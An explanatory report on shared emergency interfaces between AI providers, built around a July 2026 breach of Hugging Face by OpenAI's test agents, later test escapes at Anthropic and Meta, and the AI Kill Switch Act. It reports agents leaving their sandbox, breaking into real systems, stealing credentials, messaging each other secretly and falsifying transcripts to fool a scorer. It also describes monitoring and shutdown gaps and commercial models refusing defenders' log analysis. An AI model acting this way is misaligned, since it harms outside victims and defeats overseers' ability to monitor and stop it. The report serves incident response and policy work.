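# Shared Emergency Interfaces Between AI Providers for Pausing, Logging and Reporting

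## What a shared emergency interface is

A shared emergency interface is an agreed set of messages, commands and record formats that organisations use with each other during an incident. In AI, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits. Ships, stock exchanges and fire brigades have had such arrangements for decades. AI companies can each stop their own systems and keep their own records, but they have no agreed way to ask another company to stop something, to match their records with that company's, or to pass on a warning. This matters because several companies usually run different parts of the same AI system.

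### From the provider to the tool

A provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that develops an AI model or offers it to others. Most businesses that use these models don't have their own copy. They send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to call on another. The requests often go through a cloud host such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure, which rents out computers.

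A deployer is an organisation that runs a provider's model in its own product or operations, such as a bank with a chatbot or a retailer that lets a model write to its suppliers. The deployer creates an agent by connecting the model to tools (a browser, a mailbox, a payment service) so that the model can take a series of actions by itself. Many of these tools belong to other companies. According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), the cloud host runs the environment in which the agent executes, the provider controls the model, the tool companies control their APIs, and the application's owner supplies the code and the sensitive data.

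When a model is asked to send an email, it produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the mailbox sends the email. The law professor Perez (2026) concludes in *The Law of Stop* that, because this program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a password or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model produces.

Real chains are more complicated than this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that OpenAI is a research lab, a provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. A message for "the provider" therefore still has to reach the right team. One chain may also contain several deployers, working in sequence or in parallel, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). Other chains are very short. Anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters its developer has published. Someone who runs it on their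 own machines is both host and deployer, and the developer has no record of what happens and no way to stop the model.

### Who holds the evidence

According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), each company in the chain can generally see and control only the part it manages. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains how this affects an investigation. The company that serves the model can log each request and reply, with the time, the session and the customer's account, but not what the agent went on to do elsewhere. The victim can see the harmful actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic, but nothing that identifies the model or the customer behind them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was in the victim's position in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

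Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent through the logs of the company that serves its model. An authorised body plants a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it, then asks the company to search its logs from a narrow time window for that string. In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator was not trying to hide.

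The method needs a log to search, though, and it is not obvious who has one. AWS sells access to many providers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models for up to 30 days without sharing them with Anthropic, and keeps none for Claude Opus 4.8. So even if a victim correctly works out that an agent runs on Claude and calls Anthropic, Anthropic may have no copy of the conversation.

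### Who can stop what

The power to stop an agent is at least as scattered. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent, and finds that halting it at any one of them stops it only partially.

| Where the halt happens | Who usually controls it | Why the halt is partial |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Provider | The program may still carry out instructions it already has |
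| The agent's links to its tools | Deployer | The program may retry, or switch to another tool or route |
| The server that runs the agent's program | Deployer or cloud host | Someone or something can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Provider | The program keeps running, with its earlier requests to tools still live |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not what the chips then do |
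| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

The owner of a tool can also refuse requests to it. But none of these halts recalls a sent email or reverses a payment.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what anyone ordering a stop may have to find out: where the incident comes from, which is the least disruptive measure that will end it, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. In a chain of five companies, one company will seldom have all the answers.

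### Pausing, logging and reporting

An emergency interface is used for pausing, logging and reporting. Pausing means reversibly halting a model's activity, from one session up to the whole model. A shutdown, by contrast, is a full stop that takes a deliberate decision to reverse. Logging means keeping a time-stamped record of what a system did. The linked entries from one agent run, including its prompts, its requests to tools and the results, make up a trace. Reporting means informing another company or an authority.

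Pausing, logging and reporting need separate designs, because a pause has to work in seconds or minutes, a full report may take weeks, and each goes to different people. But a weakness in one also weakens the others. For example, pausing only some users or sessions requires records that distinguish them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. A crude stop, such as a power cut, may also destroy the records that would explain the incident. A report is of little use to another company unless it contains an indicator, a detail such as a stolen password or server name that lets both companies tell they are looking at the same event.

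### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a Frontier Model Forum brief dated 12 May 2026, tries to distinguish the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably, by comparing them on four points. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

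| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security | Containment and repair |
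| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The brief gives practical reasons for keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. If sharing a finding with peers triggers a legal duty to report it, companies will share less. Near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not, belong mostly in the voluntary channel, because a reporting law broad enough to cover them all would produce so many reports that the serious cases would be hard to find. A legal duty to report also does not give anyone the capacity to respond.

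These categories do not correspond one to one with pausing, logging and reporting. Logs feed all of them, and pausing is part of incident response. An urgent alert asking another company to stop its agent, which is in the sender's servers, is harder to classify. It is not incident reporting in the Forum's sense, which means a formal notice to a government body, and it is hardly ongoing exchange among peers. It can only be incident response, which the brief covers in the least detail. The brief describes response as led mainly by the affected developer's own staff, with outside help from lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies. It does not list other providers, cloud hosts or tool owners, unless they count as "affected parties". Slides that the Frontier Model Forum presented two days later, at a workshop of the US standards institute NIST, change the direction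 of incident response from "depends on context" to two-way or many-way. This is surely right, because a company that sends a stop command needs an acknowledgement that the other side has received it or carried it out.

### Four levels at which two organisations can fail

Interoperability is the ability of systems from different makers to exchange messages and act on them correctly without special arrangements. It can fail when the systems cannot connect, when they use different message formats, when they interpret the same message differently, or when they lack the authority to act on it.

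A furniture retailer runs an agent that chases late deliveries. The agent uses one provider's model, and one of its tools is a booking service that a freight company hosts. One Saturday night the booking service is slow to confirm an order, and the agent books the shipment again, then several hundred more times. It then starts using an administrator's key that somebody left in a shared document to cancel other customers' bookings and free up lorries.

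The freight company's night engineer notices first. She blocks the key, but the agent has a second one, so she wants to reach whoever runs the model. Connection fails at this point because the requests do not include the provider's name, her only contact at the retailer is a salesman, and nobody at the provider will read the abuse form before Monday.

Suppose she gets through anyway and sends a spreadsheet of booking numbers with local times. The provider's logs list sessions and accounts in universal time and have no field for a booking number. Both companies have recorded the same event, but neither can find it in the other's files. The usual fix for mismatched formats is a schema, a fixed list of fields with their meanings and permitted values, which lets a machine match the records.

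Two people could resolve that by hand with some patience. A failure of meaning is worse because it can go unnoticed. The engineer asks the provider to "suspend" the agent. The provider uses "suspend" to mean refusing a customer's new sessions while letting running ones finish, so it replies "done" while the agent's running session continues the cancellations.

Real organisations have not yet agreed on even more basic terms. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It found no common framework for analysing such cases and no clear threshold for when they should trigger an emergency response. A year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still listed gaps between how organisations define, monitor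 and report incidents.

Now suppose the provider's duty officer understands what the engineer wants and has found the right session. He still has to decide whether he may stop it. The session belongs to a paying customer, the retailer, and the caller is a stranger who could work for a competitor. The retailer could quickly give permission, but the one employee who looks after the agent is asleep. The officer has good reason to be cautious. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's rights at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

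The law does not settle the matter for the duty officer either, and even a perfect schema would not change that. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act splits duties between model providers, system providers and deployers. By Perez's count, the Act gives four actors, three of them private, the power to halt a system, and connects them only by a chain of notifications.

### What exists in December 2026

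Companies have their own controls, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists the usual ones. A deployer can disable an application or contain a compromised connection to another service. A provider can revoke API access, isolate the endpoints that serve a model, return to an earlier version known to be safe, or restrict what agents can do. The list also includes a step for deployers to "coordinate with providers", but they have no standard channel for doing so.

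Several groups have also proposed draft formats for agents' logs and incident reports, though *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes its reporting template as a starting point rather than a finished specification. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share some threat information under a confidential agreement, but the Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* still described interoperability with incident-reporting channels as an aim.

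None of this amounts to a common interface, and governments have not supplied one. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and deals with each company's internal controls, audits and board oversight. Perez reviewed forty laws, standards and company frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and none of the forty provides for a halt at several places at once.

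## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which a model must find a working attack on a piece of software. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure its models' full abilities, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

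According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appear to relate to the test, according to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

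A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. The company needed nine more days to find and stop the last running version of the model family behind the attack.

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Monitoring raises an alert; on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required | |
| 5–7 July | Staff open a security incident, rebuild a server and resume testing | |
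| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the intrusion | Agents break into production systems |
| 16 July | | Discloses the attack but cannot name its source |
| 17 July | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer | |
| 19 July | A new alert; staff begin stopping test runs | |
| 20 July | Asks Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials | Has already replaced two of them; the companies realise they have the same case |
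| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |
| 23 July | Staff report the model family's workloads shut down | |
| 25 July | Stops all training and use of the main model | |
| 29 July | Finds and stops one more version from the same family | |

Nearly everything in the OpenAI column comes from OpenAI. Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six unpaid days at its offices studying how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, so METR and Redwood have no findings on the company's response. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals.

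### The warnings before the breach

The alert on Saturday 27 June was for a port sweep in OpenAI's research network, meaning something was checking which machines would accept a connection. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents, which should have been working in isolation, were leaving each other messages on an internal server. The on-call staff knew all this when they advised that the run could continue.

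The agents carried on until the server failed on 4 July. Staff opened a security incident the next day, found that someone or something had gained administrator access, and took the server offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), another internal team had already noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or what it implied. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts these among several missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

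A shared interface would not have helped here, because the people who had seen agents on the internet, those who had seen the port sweep and those who could have kept the tests switched off all worked for the same company. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has since published a post-mortem for security chiefs. One of its authors writes on a SANS page that it covers human owners for each agent and shutdown authority that managers grant in advance, which are also arrangements within a company.

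OpenAI did send one outside warning in this period. On 6 July, a day after opening the incident, it told the software company JFrog about the flaw that the agents had exploited in JFrog's product. Security teams have an established routine for reporting flaws to software makers, but there was no comparable routine for telling other AI companies that agents in a hacking test had taken over a server, although that information was arguably more useful.

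Detection on the weekend of the intrusion also depended mostly on each company's own monitoring. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert even the researchers running the test. OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which software reads the models' reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, with help from a language model that sorts its security alerts. It later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this took longer on the weekend of the attack.

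### How two investigations became one

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that its developer was testing. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) offers two possibilities, both incorrect: a commercial model whose user had bypassed its restrictions, or an open-weight model without restrictions.

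If Hugging Face had called every large provider that week and asked each to check for a customer attacking it, an OpenAI employee could have searched every customer account and truthfully reported finding nothing. Chocron and colleagues propose searching a provider's logs for a planted string, but that would also have failed unless the search covered internal research.

The disclosure told users to replace their access tokens and gave an email address for questions. It included no server names, account names or other indicators. The next day, 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, but neither company had any reason then to exchange information about it.

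OpenAI's alert of 19 July came from unusual activity on its own network, which staff did not at first link to Hugging Face. While investigating, they found that the agents had been keeping files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account on the storage service of another company, which OpenAI identifies only as "Organization 1". On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them, and OpenAI thus discovered that it was responsible for the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs this exchange from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

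Hugging Face then reported two more overlaps. During its investigation, it had found the hostname of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account.

These three indicators vary in strength as evidence. Two intruders can hold the same stolen key, especially if it has leaked publicly, as 14 of the user tokens the agents collected had. OpenAI therefore writes that the credentials made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. The appearance of an OpenAI server's name in the investigation of an attack on another company is much harder to explain innocently. The storage account also linked the cases, because the agents had used it from 9 to 13 July to hold material from both Hugging Face and OpenAI.

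Of the delays in this case, a shared interface would most plausibly have shortened the three days from 17 to 20 July. If Hugging Face had been able to send the hostname and the account name privately to every provider, OpenAI could have recognised its own server without waiting for another alert. Hugging Face could also have reported stolen keys without revealing them, by sending a fingerprint computed from each key. A recipient who holds the same key can use the fingerprint to confirm the match, but it is useless to anyone else.

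This assumes that Hugging Face had the indicators by 17 July and that the message would have reached someone at OpenAI who could see its research systems. Hugging Face's disclosure says that it used its analysis to extract indicators, but OpenAI's report does not say when the hostname was discovered or what it looked like, so it is hard to tell whether Hugging Face could have identified the hostname's owner unaided.

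An earlier match would mainly have helped OpenAI, whose own network the agents were attacking from 13 to 19 July. It would not have protected Hugging Face, because the intrusion there was already over.

Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement (the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). But the two companies matched the attack to OpenAI's agents through their own contact, four days after the disclosure. During those four days, nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out that the model was Chinese. Schneier thinks that if it had been, the result would have been an international crisis.

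### Commercial models refused to read the logs

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, far too many to read quickly by hand, so it turned to AI models. It first tried leading commercial models, which meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* names the commercial models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus.

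Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The work then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to the refusals. It probably lost little, because it hosts AI models and has the hardware and staff to run one. A hospital or a small software firm could be delayed much longer. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

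Each provider sets its own filters, so one company could fix this part of the problem alone. OpenAI (2026) did so for Hugging Face after the breach by admitting it to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models. But approval is of limited use once the analysis is finished, and an attacker might pose as a responder with an urgent request. Providers would have to agree beforehand on who counts as a responder and how to prove it. A shared list would save a victim from applying to several companies during an attack.

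Even with access to a provider's models, some victims would do better to keep their data on their own systems. If Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model, it would have sent live credentials and details of its defences to the company whose agents were attacking it.

### Whose records to trust

No single company had a full record of the agents' activity. The agents had used a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a base for the attack. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base. It compared them with its own platform logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other, which Hugging Face could not see.

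On 21 July The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the two companies' first public accounts gave materially different ways into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI cited stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, while Hugging Face cited a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later timeline shows that these were parts of the same attack, in which the agents used leaked accounts to upload the dataset, which then exploited the flaw. A common log format might have made this obvious sooner, although both accounts were short public summaries that would have left out detail in any format.

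More worryingly, the agents tampered with their own records. They looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read them for signs of cheating. METR and Redwood found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts that they evaluated. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. It is not clear how both statements can be right, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. A company that receives another company's trace would be wise to check it against a record that the agent could not reach, as Hugging Face was able to do with its platform logs.

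### Telling the victims

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were responsible. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next, so a faster channel could have saved hours at most. Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face. That is accurate as a count from 11 July, but for nearly all of that time OpenAI did not yet know of its models' role.

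The smaller victims waited longer to be notified. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used leaked credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and that it would continue to notify the services' owners. The attack had used one of those accounts as a relay and another for storage. Finding such accounts takes investigation, even with a shared message format. Once OpenAI had found an account, it could contact only the service, which then had to find its customer. A standing list of emergency contacts would help OpenAI reach the service faster but would not help the service reach its customer.

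Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem that summer and worked with the affected service to handle it. On 28 July it discovered that agents in one of its own hacking tests had been trying to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On its own, AISI could hardly have reached the users those agents had dealt with. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it informed GitHub, which helped to notify them and to remove what the agents had left behind.

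### Ten days to stop a model

A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the machines hosting their test environment.

AISI responded faster than OpenAI, ending every run and isolating the machines within an hour of its alert. But it had only 122 runs to deal with, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI's agents had also been misbehaving since 25 July, three days before anyone noticed.

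The model kept running after OpenAI stopped the test runs. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload that used the model family. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a model to get answers from it) for the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training, that had been running with little traffic. OpenAI does not explain why anything was left to stop on 25 July if all the workloads had ended by 23 July.

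Agents based on a different internal model were also involved. On 19 July, in a separate test run, they found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping only the main model would not have stopped these agents.

All of this delay originated inside OpenAI, which owned the models, the tests and the machines, and needed nobody's permission. OpenAI has since been building tools to halt tests across the company. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act followed the breach.

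Still, the sequence shows how an acknowledgement between companies could mislead. If Hugging Face had been able to send a stop command on the evening of 19 July, OpenAI could have answered "stopped", meaning only that the test runs had stopped. Hugging Face might well have thought the whole model had stopped, though parts of it ran for another ten days. An acknowledgement would have to state which runs and which versions of the model had stopped, on which systems, and what the sender had not yet checked.

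### The same fault at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and eventually reviewed 141,006 runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, starting in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models could reach the internet without escaping their test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that set it up, had left it connected. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access and that everything it could see was a simulation.

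The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks. For up to three months, neither the attacker's developer nor the victims knew about them, so nobody could have sent a message, however good the channel. Anthropic had identified all three cases by Friday 24 July and sent its notices on Monday 27 July. Three days later, it was still trying to contact the third organisation. An emergency contact list might have saved some of that time, although a company that has never heard of Irregular or thought of itself as part of the AI industry may not be on one.

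One of the fastest stops of the summer involved no contact between companies. A Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Anthropic gave PyPI the relevant indicators much later, when it found the incident in its review.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service during a test, again in an environment that Irregular had misconfigured. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed.

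A shared alert would have been most useful here. Anthropic told Irregular about the fault on 27 July, and from then on anyone else with models in the same environment needed to know. Reuters gives no date for Meta's incident or for when Meta found out. A prompt warning to all of Irregular's clients could have prevented the break-in if it happened after 27 July, or brought it to light sooner if it happened earlier, in which case the victim would also have heard sooner. The useful details in such a warning are the test environment's name and version, but a form designed around stolen passwords and server names might have no fields for them.

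Anthropic might also have started its review earlier. It began two days after learning that another company's agents had escaped a test, and by then OpenAI had known for over two weeks that something in its own tests had taken over a server. A short notice on 6 July, sent to other AI companies as well as to JFrog, could have led Anthropic to discover the April break-ins in the first half of July.

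Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to sealed test environments, checks before each test, explicit limits in the instructions, and live monitoring that alerts a person and ends the run (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The list does not cover whom a tester should notify when a run goes wrong, or whether the tester should warn its other clients.

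## The AI Kill Switch Act and the shutdown controls of AI companies

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives. The bill would let the US government order an AI company to stop a model.

The breach drew attention to the bill but probably had little influence on its contents. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The bill mainly addresses models that go wrong after they are on sale and in customers' hands, whereas the agents in July were still being tested.

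### Which companies the bill covers

The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would run the scheme through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that protects computer networks.

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have taken at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

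The words "incorporates" and "hosted service" extend the bill beyond model developers. It could also cover a cloud host that sells access to another company's model, or a large software firm that builds one into its product. It would not cover most deployers, including the furniture retailer in the earlier example, whose agent cancelled other people's freight bookings. The bill would not require that retailer to be able to stop its agent.

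The revenue condition could exempt a company's newest and most capable system. A model that went on sale this January earned nothing last year, so if the $500 million has to come from that model alone, it would escape the rules until next January at the earliest. The Secretary could close this gap when updating both definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

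### Four required capabilities

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to make each covered company maintain the technical ability to do four things.

| Required ability | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | The model produces no more answers | Programs acting on answers they already have |
| End user access | Customers can no longer reach the model | The company's own research and tests |
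| Suspend an account, user or "use pattern" | Use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky | Other customers' use, and the same operator under a new account |
| Shut down | The bill does not define this | Copies outside the company's control |

The difference between the first two would have mattered in July. OpenAI could have cut off every customer without affecting the agents, because no customer was running them.

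Suspension by "use pattern" is the most promising of the four for an incident that involves more than one company, because the victim does not need to know whose account the agent runs on. The freight company's engineer could describe her attacker as a session that cancels hundreds of bookings an hour, and a provider with suitable logs could search for matching sessions.

The bill does not define "shut down". This is a serious weakness, because a government official and a company could easily disagree about the term, as the engineer and the provider did about "suspend". One might mean that the model stops answering, and the other that every saved version is offline. The bill also sets no time limit on a shutdown and no conditions for restarting a model.

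### The graduated measures and their origin

The bill lists several steps short of shutting a model down. A company could slow the model's answers, limit its users or give it less computing power. It could disable one capability, such as running code, or suspend the model altogether. It could also move an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The term goes back to a 2023 paper, *Deployment Corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Deployment Corrections* draws on the way security teams handle computer intrusions. It proposes a set of responses for developers who find that a model already in use is dangerous: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, banning certain applications,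 and shutting the model down.

The paper also recommended that developers agree with their customers beforehand that the developers may take these steps, and that developers, standards bodies and regulators work out a common way of using them. Both recommendations are largely missing from the bill. An advance agreement with the customer would have helped the provider's duty officer, who hesitated to stop a paying customer's agent at a stranger's request.

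The bill requires the Secretary only to "consider" requiring the graduated measures, and throttling is not among the four mandatory abilities. The Secretary could therefore order a company to slow a model down when the company had never built a way to do it. A summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu gives the impression that the graduated measures are mandatory, because it lists the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system among the requirements.

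Standards for carrying out a shutdown would be voluntary, and the Secretary would have 180 days to publish them, so companies might have to comply with the rules three months before seeing the standards. In the meantime, each company would presumably build its own controls, with its own commands and terminology.

### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

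- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

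Only the second requires harm. This sensibly lets the government act early, but the fourth is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Read literally, the bill would require the company to report that as a covered incident within 15 days.

None of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) contrasts this exclusion with the July breach, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models and the incident with the British institute's runaway agents also began in tests.

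OpenAI's lawyers might lose the argument. The bill defines red-teaming as something that takes place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and a test with 898 set tasks is surely structured. A better rule would exclude only activity that stays inside the test environment, since an agent that breaks into another company's servers does the same damage whether its developer was selling it or testing it.

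### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate, and it may include any of the four required abilities. The company would then have three duties, all "as soon as practicable":

1. Preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the records that a running system sends back to its operator.
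2. Notify the model's operators and users, as far as possible, of the order and how it might affect them.
3. Confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

The duty to preserve evidence starts when the order is issued, and some of that evidence may be gone by then. AWS keeps no prompts or outputs for some of the models it sells. The notice goes to the model's users, not to those it has harmed, so Hugging Face would have had no right to one. Other providers would not be notified of the order either.

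The Secretary must then verify the company's confirmation by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. This is one of the bill's best features, because an auditor might have caught the version that was still running in July when OpenAI's staff reported the model family shut down. The bill would be better if it also specified what a confirmation must contain, such as a list of the versions stopped and the systems checked, and gave the auditor a deadline.

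A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it files within 60 days.

Fines could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. A company that only just meets the revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so even the smaller fine could exceed that revenue. However, fines require notice and a hearing. The bill does not let officials switch anything off themselves, so if a company refused to stop, the government's fastest remedy would be to go to court.

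All of this depends on the Secretary knowing which company to address, and in the week after the July attack, nobody knew. The bill gives victims no way to request an order and doesn't define a message that one company could send to another. It connects each company to the government, which might be useful once somebody has identified the model, but it leaves that identification to others.

### The bill's status and its rivals

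In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks before newly elected members take their seats in January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its chances may improve in the new Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post in the House.

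A simpler bill has already stalled in the Senate. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill would require a shutdown mechanism in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave the decision to use it with the company. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first. A day earlier, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that senators from both parties expected no AI legislation to advance.

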